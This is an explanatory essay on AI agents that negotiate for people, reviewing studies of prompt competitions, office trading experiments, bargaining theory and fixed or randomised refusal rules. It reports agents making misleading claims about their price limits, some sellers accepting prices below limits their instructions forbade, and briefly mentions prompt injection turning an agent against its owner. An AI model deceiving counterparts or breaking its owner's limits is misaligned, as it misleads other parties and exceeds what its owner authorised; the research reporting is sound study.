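A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose results were published in *PNAS* in 2026, provides a much larger sample. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents. The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, produced 451 agents, which negotiated with each other 180,098 times. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The rental contract and job offer each involved several issues, so the agents could increase the total value by trading one issue for another.

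The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. They compared these ratings with how the agents did.

Across all negotiations, including those without a deal, warmer agents earned more for themselves in all three scenarios because they reached more deals. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points in the two contract talks, while more dominant agents earned more points there and got better prices for the chair. Dominant agents lost much of this advantage because they failed to reach a deal more often.

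Angry sellers faced the same trade-off in *Deal Me Maybe*, but here the agents had many different instructions and met many different opponents. These results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size, because with this many negotiations even a small difference can be statistically significant. The entrants also chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. For example, warm agents asked more questions, possibly because their prompts told them to.

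MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" called for "ruthless tactics" and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals and at claiming a large share of their value.

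The example of Therapist 2.0 suggests that a friendly tone doesn't require soft terms. The ruthless agent was probably harsher in its demands as well as its tone, so we can't tell whether the other agents walked away because of its tone or its prices. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals and set a walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, and didn't rely particularly on either a friendly or a ruthless style.

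### A threat, a cue or an order to quit

Simulated anger could affect a negotiation between AI agents in three ways. The other agent might take it as a threat to refuse a deal and offer more to avoid that. The other agent might also concede because it has learned from human writing that people tend to give way to someone who is angry. Or the angry agent might treat its own anger as an instruction to quit.

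The results for angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* fit the last explanation best. The buyer decided whether to end the talks, and usually ended them whatever the seller offered. That can't work as a threat, because a proposer who expects every offer to be refused has no reason to offer more than a cent.

In the experiments with chosen emotions, the gains look more like the effect of emotional cues than of threats. A desperate buyer will accept a bad deal, so a calculating seller should hold its price, yet pretending to be desperate improved results against GPT-4. DeepSeek sellers also conceded to sadness and fear. Sellers with the same costs and goals but different models conceded to different emotions, which more likely reflects differences in training than a calculation of the risk of refusal.

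It can be sensible for an agent to give way to a credible threat, since the alternative is to lose the deal, but it wastes its owner's money if it gives way to an angry tone from an agent that would have accepted the original price. An agent that ignored tone and looked only at offers and past refusals would avoid this mistake, but it would also miss a real warning that the other side was about to leave.

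None of these experiments separated anger's effect on the sender from its effect on the receiver. Researchers could do this by having a calm program make every offer and decide when to accept, while a second program rewrote its messages in an angry voice. If the other agent still conceded more, the anger would be working on the receiver. The researchers could then have that agent play many rounds in which angry messages never led to a refusal. If it had been conceding because it took anger as a threat to refuse, it would concede less as it learned this, but a trained-in response to angry language might keep costing its owner money until somebody retrained the model.

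## What makes AI negotiators lose money or miss deals today?

Most owners will tell their agents what to buy or sell, set a limit, and leave the haggling to the model, without ever asking it to sound angry. Such an agent can lose its owner money by accepting worse terms than it could have got, or miss a deal that would have benefited both owners. Optimists about AI agents mostly expect them to fix the second problem.

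### Why cheap bargaining should help

Suppose a used book is worth $4 to its owner and $12 to a stranger, so a sale would create $8 of value. Somebody has to write the listing, answer messages, haggle and arrange a handover. If buyer and seller each spend half an hour on this and value their time at $20 an hour, the sale costs them $20 in total, so it doesn't happen. Economists call such expenses transaction costs. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would keep making deals until no worthwhile one remained, whoever owned what at the start.

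Peyman Shahidi and several co-authors took up this idea in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They expect AI agents to cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting so sharply that markets could work very differently. The $8 book would then be worth selling. They also foresee new obstacles, such as agents congesting markets with enquiries and sellers deliberately making prices hard to compare.

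Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 that gave some idea of what such a market would be like. For a week, agents running on the company's Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the office chat system without checking back with anyone.

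The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met afterwards to exchange the goods. Many of the items were cheap. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, a purchase few people would bother to negotiate themselves. Of the participants, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. The experiment had no comparison group of people haggling for themselves, so nobody knows how many of these sales would have happened without the agents.

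### Deals that private information prevents

Some worthwhile deals would fail even if bargaining took no time or money. Suppose the lowest price the seller of a used laptop would accept is either $300 or $480, and the highest price the buyer would pay is either $320 or $500. Each possibility is equally likely, and each side knows only its own limit.

| Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Gain from a deal |
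|---|---|---|
| $300 | $500 | $200 |
| $300 | $320 | $20 |
| $480 | $500 | $20 |
| $480 | $320 | None |

If a way of bargaining closed all three worthwhile deals, a buyer with a limit of $500 could pretend that its limit was $320. It would get no deal with a seller whose minimum was $480, but half the time it would meet a seller whose minimum was $300, pay at most $320 and gain at least $180. Pretending would therefore be worth at least $90 on average, and the buyer would be honest only if honesty were worth at least as much. An honest buyer would gain at most $20 from the $480 seller, so to average $90 it would have to gain at least $160 from the $300 seller.

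Likewise, the $300 seller could pretend to need $480 and would still sell to the $500 buyer half the time. To have no reason to pretend, it too has to gain at least $160 when it meets that buyer. Together the two would need $320, but they have only $200 to share, so at least one of them does better by pretending. If both pretend, the most valuable of the three deals fails.

A fixed price of $400 would remove the temptation, because nothing either agent says could change it. But only the $200 deal would close at that price, which would yield an average of $50 out of a possible $60.

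Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this result in 1983, for limits that can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges. As Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, no way of bargaining can close every worthwhile deal if nobody loses by taking part, each side does best by being honest, and no outsider puts in money. When both limits are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the best possible arrangement closes a deal only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. This misses 44 per cent of worthwhile deals but only about 16 per cent of the total gain, because the missed deals are the ones with the smallest gains.

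The traders in this theorem are calm, calculate perfectly and want only money. They still miss deals because each gains by hiding the worst price it would accept, so taking anger out of bargaining doesn't prevent these missed deals.

Agents that follow a fairness rule can get stuck too. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that apply the same rule to different estimates of a product's value. Suppose both aim to split the gain evenly on a laptop that the seller would sell for as little as $300. The seller's agent estimates that the buyer values it at $500, so it asks for $400. The buyer's agent has better information about the buyer's needs, estimates $380 and offers $340. If neither moves, there is no deal, although any price between $300 and $380 would have suited both the buyer and the seller.

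### What a stronger model is worth

Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of its office market. In the real version and one of the extra ones, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

The price of an item depended on which model was bargaining. Among items that sold at least twice across the four versions, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. A Haiku buyer would therefore pay an Opus seller about $5 more than an Opus buyer would pay a Haiku seller for the same item, when the average price was only about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

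These estimates come from completed sales, which didn't happen at random. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding promising buyers, which would make them look like stronger hagglers than they were.

A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without wasting any. Haiku's users also completed about two fewer deals each, which could mean that some worthwhile deals were never made. But the agents competed in the same small market, so some of those deals may have gone to Opus users instead.

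People didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Owners who can't tell that their agent bargains badly have no reason to replace it, so weak bargainers may stay in use longer than one would expect from their losses.

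Telling agents to negotiate hard had little effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for that, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggression didn't pay less, and sellers who asked for it were no more likely to sell. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one haggled throughout as a downtrodden cowboy at its owner's request.

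Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested the same question with more repetitions. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

### Giving way too quickly

Bergemann and colleagues looked at what stronger models do differently. They had five models from 2024 and 2025 negotiate over 600 product listings, with every model playing buyer and seller against every other model and against itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent had a private limit and up to ten rounds, in which it could make a binding offer, answer one, send a message, look up past prices or quit. The prompts included bargaining advice and told the agents never to accept a deal that broke their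 limit.

A worthwhile deal existed for 400 of the listings. The table shows how much of the available gain each model took on those, counting failed negotiations as zero:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers did better partly because they always named the first price. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst and also conceded fastest. In each round it gave up, on average, 67 per cent of the gap between its last offer and its limit, while o3 gave up 47 per cent. If both had a limit of $500 and started by offering $400, Flash would next offer $467 and then $489, while o3 would offer $447 and then $472.

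Although Flash was an accommodating buyer, it closed only 86.4 per cent of the worthwhile deals, the lowest rate of any buyer in the tournament, compared with 98.0 per cent for o3. But missed deals explain little of the gap between their takes. If Flash had closed deals as often as o3 while keeping its own usual terms, its take would have risen from 21.0 to about 24 per cent. The other 22 points or so of the gap came from accepting worse prices.

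As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. But o3 then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6 per cent of the worthwhile deals, so its high demands lost it few deals. In the MIT competition, by contrast, cold and ruthless agents tended to do worse, according to MIT Sloan. An opponent can wait for a high opening price to fall, but has less reason to stay if the other side shows no sign of moving. The five models differ in many other ways, though, so quick concessions may be a result of weak bargaining as well as a cause.

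In the remaining 200 listings, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right result was no deal. Buyers almost never broke their limits, but some sellers did when they faced o3. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5 per cent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent, although their instructions forbade it. When o3 bargained with itself, it never sold below its limit. The weaker sellers were exploitable in a stricter sense than the responder who takes one cent, because they ended up worse off than if they had refused to bargain.

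Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran bargaining games with ten models, some released in the second half of 2026. When Claude Sonnet 5 knew nothing about the other side's limit, it tried to accept an offer worse for it than no deal in 8.9 per cent of negotiations. It never did so when it knew both limits.

### Agents that don't know what their owners want

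An agent can bargain well and still buy the wrong thing. In Anthropic's office market, one person's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent's only information came from a short interview, and nobody could correct it once trading started.

In the book swap, Anthropic measured how well the agents understood their owners. Participants ranked ten books, and each agent ranked the same books after a five-minute chat with its owner. For any two books, the agent's order matched its owner's 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the participants.

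This weakens the case that agents reduce transaction costs, because they save their owners time on haggling but lack their owners' knowledge. A person haggling over a book knows whether they want to read it. An owner has to spend time explaining this to an agent, and that time is also a transaction cost.

### Does it help to know the other side's limit?

If hidden limits prevent deals, revealing them might help, but it also looks risky, because a seller who knows a buyer would pay $500 can ask for $499. Companies already profit from estimating what customers will pay. Xie cites a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 per cent over the best single price and cut consumers' total gain by 23 per cent, although more than 60 per cent of consumers got a lower price.

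AI agents sometimes fail to use what they know about the other side's limit, meaning the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, buyer and seller named a price at the same time and could attach a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Sometimes both agents knew both limits, and sometimes one or both knew only a range for the other's limit.

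When copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained with each other, the side with less information got more of the gain. The buyer took about 70 per cent when only the seller knew both sides' price limits, and the seller took 68 per cent when only the buyer knew them. The other four models showed the same pattern.

Opening offers explain this. Suppose a rice seller won't go below $1.80, and the buyer knows only that this limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer may open at $1.25, which the seller could never accept. A buyer who knows the limit has no reason to go that low and may open at $1.80. The final price depends on the midpoint of the two opening offers, so the uninformed buyer's low bid pulls it down. In about two thirds of the negotiations, the uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit, and the informed agents opened more softly and conceded more.

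The informed agents tried to mislead. In one negotiation, a seller whose minimum was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. Another model judged honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full candour, and the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. Other judges gave different scores but a similar ranking. The misleading claims brought no better prices, but an agent that partly trusts its opponent remains vulnerable to a more skilful liar. Anthropic also warns of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that makes an agent act against its owner's wishes.

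Knowing the limits was much more profitable in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, where agents took turns making offers. One version was an ultimatum game, with only one offer and one reply. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer got 68.8 per cent of the gain when the agents knew only that a worthwhile deal existed, and 97.3 per cent when they knew the exact limits. When the buyer made the offer and both knew the limits, the seller got 0.4 per cent, or four cents on a gain of $10. This is close to the textbook solution for players who care only about money.

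These shares cover only deals that closed, not any offers that responders refused. Still, many GPT-5.1 responders evidently accepted deals that gave them almost nothing. Proposers who didn't know the exact limit were more generous, presumably because a greedy offer might have gone past it.

Longer talks made the splits more even for most models. With six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5 per cent of the gain if they started and 32.6 per cent if the buyer did. Claude Opus 5.5 split the gain almost evenly. Grok 4.7 hardly changed, and its sellers took 98.7 per cent when they started. Some agents also behaved as if they had learned to exploit the deadline. When the limits were known, GPT-5.1 was more than three times as likely to hold out until the last possible offer, and three quarters of those last offers demanded more than its previous one.

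### Knowing everything and still missing the deal

Once both sides' limits are known, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no longer rules out full efficiency, but agents can still miss deals because they fight over how to split the gains. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one final price for one item. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

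Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $50 and the buyer might bid $70, and they trade at $60. If both know both figures, the seller might ask for $70 and the buyer might bid $50, each knowing the other would still gain at that price. They then fail to trade and miss out on a combined gain of $40.

The agents did much the same. The table compares auctions in which they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked with auctions in which they knew every exact value and cost:

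| Model | Gain realised, rankings only | Gain realised, exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The result also held when agents faced different models. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, and all six pairs did 5 to 15 percentage points worse in auctions with exact figures.

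Exact figures did help in other settings. In a game where two agents swapped goods that they valued differently, Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gain rose from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent because it found better swaps. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models did better when they knew exact values. With two kinds, some of the stronger models used this knowledge to take more for themselves. When one GPT-6 Sol agent was better placed to do this, its gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and its partner's fell by 22.5, about twice as much.

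A mediator program solved this problem in the experiments. It had the exact values and proposed the swap with the largest total gain, which either agent could refuse. The results were close to the best possible.

### Training agents to earn more

Developers can train a model to bargain harder, but it may then close fewer deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its profit, which made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, both became aggressive, prices moved in the seller's favour, and their combined gain was smaller than the untrained models'. The untrained models had closed between 97.5 and 100 per cent of deals.

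The theorem doesn't explain that loss, because the buyer's limit in these games was always above the seller's. Rice sellers' lowest acceptable prices ranged from $1.20 to $2.10, and buyers' highest ranged from $2.10 to $3.00. A price of $2.10 would have suited everyone, but the agents lost money by holding out.

Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models in two stages and saw the opposite problem in the second. In the first stage, the models imitated recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but lowered the number of deals. In the second, they practiced against GPT-4.1 with rewards for good results, which restored the number of deals but lost part of the extra share. The researchers attribute this to the rewards, which didn't distinguish between walking away from a bad offer and accepting one. The debt-collecting agents in the experiments with chosen emotions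 had a similar reward, under which giving in completely scored higher than any refusal.

Present agents may be fairly efficient partly because they are poor at exploiting what they know. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem describes traders who always conceal their limits and press every advantage, and two such traders miss deals that two softer ones would have made. Skill doesn't always lead to missed deals, since o3 had both the highest share and the highest deal rate. But four of its five opponents were weaker, and an agent can hold out for more at little risk when the other side is likely to give in.

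### Which losses a refusal would prevent

Anger is supposed to protect people by making others believe that they will refuse a bad offer. The same protection would cure some of these losses and leave others untouched or make them worse:

| Loss | Would a believable minimum prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A buyer gives up most of its room in every round | Mostly. An opponent who knows where the buyer will stop gains nothing by waiting for more. |
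| The side that answers a single offer gets a few cents | Yes, if the proposer knows about the minimum before making the offer. |
| A seller agrees to a price below its own limit | Yes, and the refusal works even if nobody expected it. |
| An agent believes false claims about the other side's limit | Partly. A minimum limits the damage but doesn't reveal the truth. |
| Both sides hide their limits and a small deal fails | No. Firmer minimums would cause more such failures. |
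| Two agents apply the same fairness rule to different estimates | No. The deal fails because both refuse to move. |
| Well-informed traders price each other out of an auction | No. Each is already holding out for too much. |
| The agent buys something its owner doesn't want | No. |

The gap between strong and weak models belongs partly in each group. In Anthropic's market, Opus and Haiku each sold the same lab-grown ruby. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. If Haiku had refused to go below $40 and still found a buyer, its owner would have recovered $5 of the $30 difference. Haiku lost the other $25 by asking too little at the start.

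## Can a fixed rule for refusing offers do the work of anger?

Haiku's owner lost money on the ruby partly because nothing stopped the agent from selling below its asking price. An owner can prevent this by setting a minimum price in advance and giving the agent no way to lower it. The agent then refuses bad offers as an angry person would, even when refusing leaves its owner worse off, though nobody feels or shows any emotion.

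### A minimum the agent cannot lower

A delegate's instructions can be hard to change. Schelling's example is a messenger who carries an offer so far from home that he can't consult the person who sent him before time runs out. A delegate may also have his own reasons to refuse. An insurance company has to consider its reputation in later claims, so its threat to sue is easier to believe than a motorist's, which may be a bluff.

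A price limit in an AI agent's prompt is less binding than the messenger's instructions, since some GPT-4.1 sellers sold to o3 for less than the minimum in their prompts. An owner who wants a firm minimum can enforce it outside the language model, with a short program that blocks any acceptance below that price. Even if the other side persuades the model to accept less, the sale won't go through.

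The owner still has to decide how high the minimum should be. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $400 for a laptop, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $420, $440, $460, $480 or $500. The buyer learns the minimum the seller has set and makes a single offer, which matches that minimum if it is within the buyer's limit. The possible gain from a deal, which is the buyer's limit minus $400, averages $60.

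| Seller's minimum | Buyers who can pay it | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of possible gain realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100% | $0 | $60 | 100% |
| $420 | 100% | $20 | $40 | 100% |
| $440 | 80% | $32 | $24 | 93% |
| $460 | 60% | $36 | $12 | 80% |
| $480 | 40% | $32 | $4 | 60% |

The seller does best with a minimum of $460, which two buyers in five cannot pay. This minimum protects the seller but wastes a fifth of the possible gain. A seller who refused anything below $460 out of anger would get the same results.

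A fixed minimum can lose deals with opponents who could pay it but think it unfair. Suppose a responder in the ten-dollar game refuses anything below $5, and meets a proposer who believes whoever finds a deal deserves 60 per cent of it. The proposer offers $4 and will not go higher. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but both get nothing. If the responder lowers its minimum to $4, it saves this deal but gives every other proposer a reason to offer $4 too.

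### Refusing some of the time

To solve this problem, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) that a negotiator accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

In his example, you are one of two programs that can get 12 points each if they fully cooperate and 8 each if they don't. You think 12 each is fair, but the other program thinks it should get 13 and you 11. If you accept that, you reward it for having a self-serving idea of fairness. But you can safely accept a bargain that gives you 10 and the other program 11, because it would have done better by agreeing to 12 each, and you both still get more than 8.

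That solution requires some way to make the whole bargain smaller, such as a reduced order. In the ultimatum game the responder can only accept or refuse, but it can refuse some of the time. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested accepting the split of 11 and 13 with a probability of 80 per cent. The other program would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as it would get from the fair split. It would therefore lose nothing by proposing the unfair split, so the probability needs to be slightly lower. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) explains this version and credits it to Yudkowsky's later novel *planecrash*.

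With $10 to split and $5 as the fair share, the responder accepts any offer of $5 or more. It accepts a lower offer of *x* dollars with a probability just under

5 ÷ (10 − *x*)

The proposer keeps 10 − *x* if the responder accepts, so its average earnings are that amount times the probability, or just under $5. These are the upper limits on the probability:

| Offer | Proposer keeps if accepted | Chance of acceptance, just under | Responder's average, just under |
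|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

The responder should set its acceptance rate further below the limit as offers get worse. If it accepts $4 offers 82 per cent of the time and $2 offers 60 per cent of the time, the proposer averages $4.92 by offering $4 and $4.80 by offering $2. A proposer that refuses to offer $5 therefore still does better by offering $4 than $2.

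The random rule earns more than a fixed minimum when some proposers are stubborn. Suppose that out of 100 proposers, 90 want only money and know how the responder behaves, while ten will offer $4 no matter what. A responder that accepts anything from $4 up gets $4 from everyone, or $400 in total. A responder with a fixed minimum of $5 gets $450 from the first group and nothing from the second. A responder that follows the random rule gets the same $450, plus about $33 from the stubborn ten.

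The rule doesn't determine what counts as fair. Yudkowsky assumes that each side has some answer, and *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalizes his idea, starts by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

### When the random rule fails

In the ten-dollar game, both sides know there is $10 to divide, but an agent selling a laptop has to guess the buyer's limit. Suppose its owner will accept no less than $400 and it assumes the buyer will pay up to $500. It treats $450 as fair and accepts a lower price with a probability just under 50 ÷ (500 − price). This works if the buyer's limit really is $500, because the buyer would gain $50 at the fair price but just under $50 on average by offering less.

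If the buyer's limit is $440, the true gain is only $40, so an even split would be a price of $420. If the buyer offers that, the agent accepts less than 62.5 per cent of the time, and the buyer gains at most $12.50 on average. If the buyer offers only $400, the agent accepts almost half the time, and the buyer gains almost $20 on average. The rule gives buyers with less to spend a reason to offer as little as possible. The agent could make an exception for buyers who say they can't pay more, but then every buyer would say so.

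Readers of Samin's post pointed out that haggling causes another problem. Suppose a proposer offers $1, then offers $5 if the responder refuses. The responder accepts the first offer about 56 per cent of the time and always accepts the second if it is made. On average, the proposer gets $7.22 and the responder gets $2.78. Samin suggests refusing all early offers and drawing a random number only once the other side has made its best offer.

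But proposers can call an offer final when it isn't. The agent could protect itself by ending the talks for good after a refusal. One reader objected that this would lose worthwhile deals, because a buyer may come back with a higher offer after finding nothing cheaper elsewhere. The agent can't easily distinguish that buyer from one who was testing it.

A proposer that can return under a new name doesn't even have to raise its offer. If it offers $2 three times and the agent draws afresh each time, the agent has an almost 95 per cent chance of accepting at least once, and the proposer averages about $7.50. Yudkowsky raised a similar concern about his original principle. Selling someone half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't punish them if they can go next door and get the same deal again.

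The rule also assumes that the proposer wants money and estimates its chances correctly. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee of a financial technology company who told his boss in advance how likely he was to stay after each performance rating. The probability was 100 per cent for the top rating, 90 for an average one, 70 for a below-average one and 50 if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed.

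One reader objected that such a schedule tempts optimistic proposers to make low offers. If a proposer in the ten-dollar game thinks the responder will accept $2 three times out of four, it expects to average $6 and makes the offer. A fixed minimum removes that temptation because any offer below it is always refused. Another reader warned that in a less quantitative workplace, colleagues would see the employee as someone who plays nasty games when he doesn't get his way.

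AI proposers don't all try to maximise their earnings either. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie*, had language models play the ultimatum game for different sums against people or other AIs. Some choices matched the textbook solution, some resembled people's, and in others the models gave away considerably more than half. The models' reasoning showed that these offers took the risk of refusal into account. An agent that announced the random rule to such a proposer might earn less as a result, since the proposer would learn that $5 is always enough.

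### Being known for refusing

A responder's past decisions can deter low offers without any announcement if proposers hear about them, as Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) showed in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*. Their simplest model has two possible offers, which we can set at $4 and $1. Players take both roles, and those who earn more become more common.

Suppose everyone offers $4 and nobody knows who would take $1. Players who would take $1 can then become more common by chance. Once they make up more than two thirds of the population, offering $1 earns more on average than offering $4, so low offers take over. The minimum offers that players accept also erode this way when tempers are hidden.

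Now suppose proposers who would normally offer $4 sometimes find out who accepts low offers, and offer those players $3 on average. Players who refuse $1 now earn more than players who accept it, and the players who accept it no longer spread by chance. In a population that mixes players who offer and demand $4 with players who offer and accept $1, the first kind takes over if it starts at more than 30 per cent.

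Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any minimum they would accept. A proposer offered the smaller of its usual offer and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, it offered slightly less. When nobody learned about other people's deals, offers and minimums fell almost to zero. As more players heard about each accepted offer, both rose towards half, even if players didn't meet the same partner twice.

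Those players couldn't change their names, but an owner can rename an AI agent in seconds. In the simulation, proposers made their usual offer to anyone they had heard nothing about. A responder that could change its name would therefore accept every low offer and then clear its record by renaming itself. If every agent did this, the records would be useless and offers would presumably fall, as they did in the simulation when proposers had no information about responders.

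Proposers could respond by making low offers to every unknown agent. A new agent that really does refuse low offers would then have to lose several deals to prove it. Even a long record of refusals might be staged. An owner could have a second agent make insulting offers to the first, which would lose nothing by refusing them because both agents work for the same person.

Copying can have the opposite effect. If thousands of agents run on the same model with the same settings, one agent accepting a low offer is evidence that the others would too. An owner whose agent refuses $1 loses a dollar, while the benefit goes mostly to other people whose agents run on that model. A single owner therefore has little reason to want the agent to refuse, but the company that supplies the model does have a reason because, like Schelling's insurance company, it has thousands of later cases to consider.

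An AI proposer that starts every conversation afresh can't learn from earlier refusals unless somebody gives it a record of them. Even perfect records wouldn't necessarily lead to equal splits. Nowak and colleagues assumed that nobody demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. They note that without this assumption, if proposers knew every responder's minimum exactly, minimums would rise until responders got almost the whole sum. An agent that only sells never plays the other role, so the assumption wouldn't limit its demands.

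### Would people accept a machine's refusal?

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* tested whether people object when a machine refuses an offer on someone's behalf. The paper argued that such a refusal has no social meaning, and predicted that people would therefore find it less appropriate than a person's own refusal. In October 2025, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer from 0 to 10. Some read about a person refusing another person's offer, and others about a language model refusing for the person it represented. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others consider acceptable.

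Contrary to the prediction, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* found no significant difference overall. People rated the model's refusals of the lowest offers about a tenth of a point lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, but that difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

People were less tolerant of machines that make the offers. In a separate experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated splits that the other side could not refuse. They judged eight of the 11 possible splits less appropriate when a language model chose them, including every split that favoured the model's owner. The American participants also thought it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer if it came from a model, perhaps because the model was giving away its owner's money.

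This is encouraging for owners who want their agents to refuse low offers, but the participants were rating refusals in a one-off game. Someone who finds a refusal proper may still buy from another seller. The participants also didn't rate refusals that depended on a random draw, which might seem arbitrary, especially if the agent had accepted the same offer from someone else.

### Putting the rules in writing

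In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's Swedish article on the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. It has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

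Such a document could work like the messenger's instructions if it set a minimum that the other side could see. The owner would need to reveal this minimum but not the true limit. For example, the laptop seller's document could forbid any sale below $460 without mentioning that he would settle for $400. Buyers might suspect that he would take less than $460, but this wouldn't help them if the agent had no power to accept a lower offer.

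Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. Frequent checks would catch mistakes such as the duplicate snowboard in Anthropic's office market, but they would weaken the agent's bargaining position, because the other side would know that the agent could ask its user to lower the minimum. Schelling's messenger was in a strong position because he couldn't ask. A user could get some of the safety and keep some of the bargaining power by letting the agent ask about anything except the price.

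凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes work on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic reportedly wants its agents to be sceptical of their opponents without being too suspicious. An agent with a fixed rule on price has less need to strike this balance, because it can doubt everything the other side says and still accept a good enough offer.

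Telling an agent to be tough is a poor substitute for giving it a minimum acceptable offer. In Anthropic's book swap, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless and half to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. According to 凤凰网, some of the cooperative agents took books their owners ranked lower so that everyone would get a book.

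Michelle Vaccaro, who helped run the MIT competition, told the *Financial Times* that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that the gap could widen if the best agents go mainly to the rich. A fixed minimum price is one protection that works as well with a cheap model as with an expensive one, if the owner knows what the item is worth.

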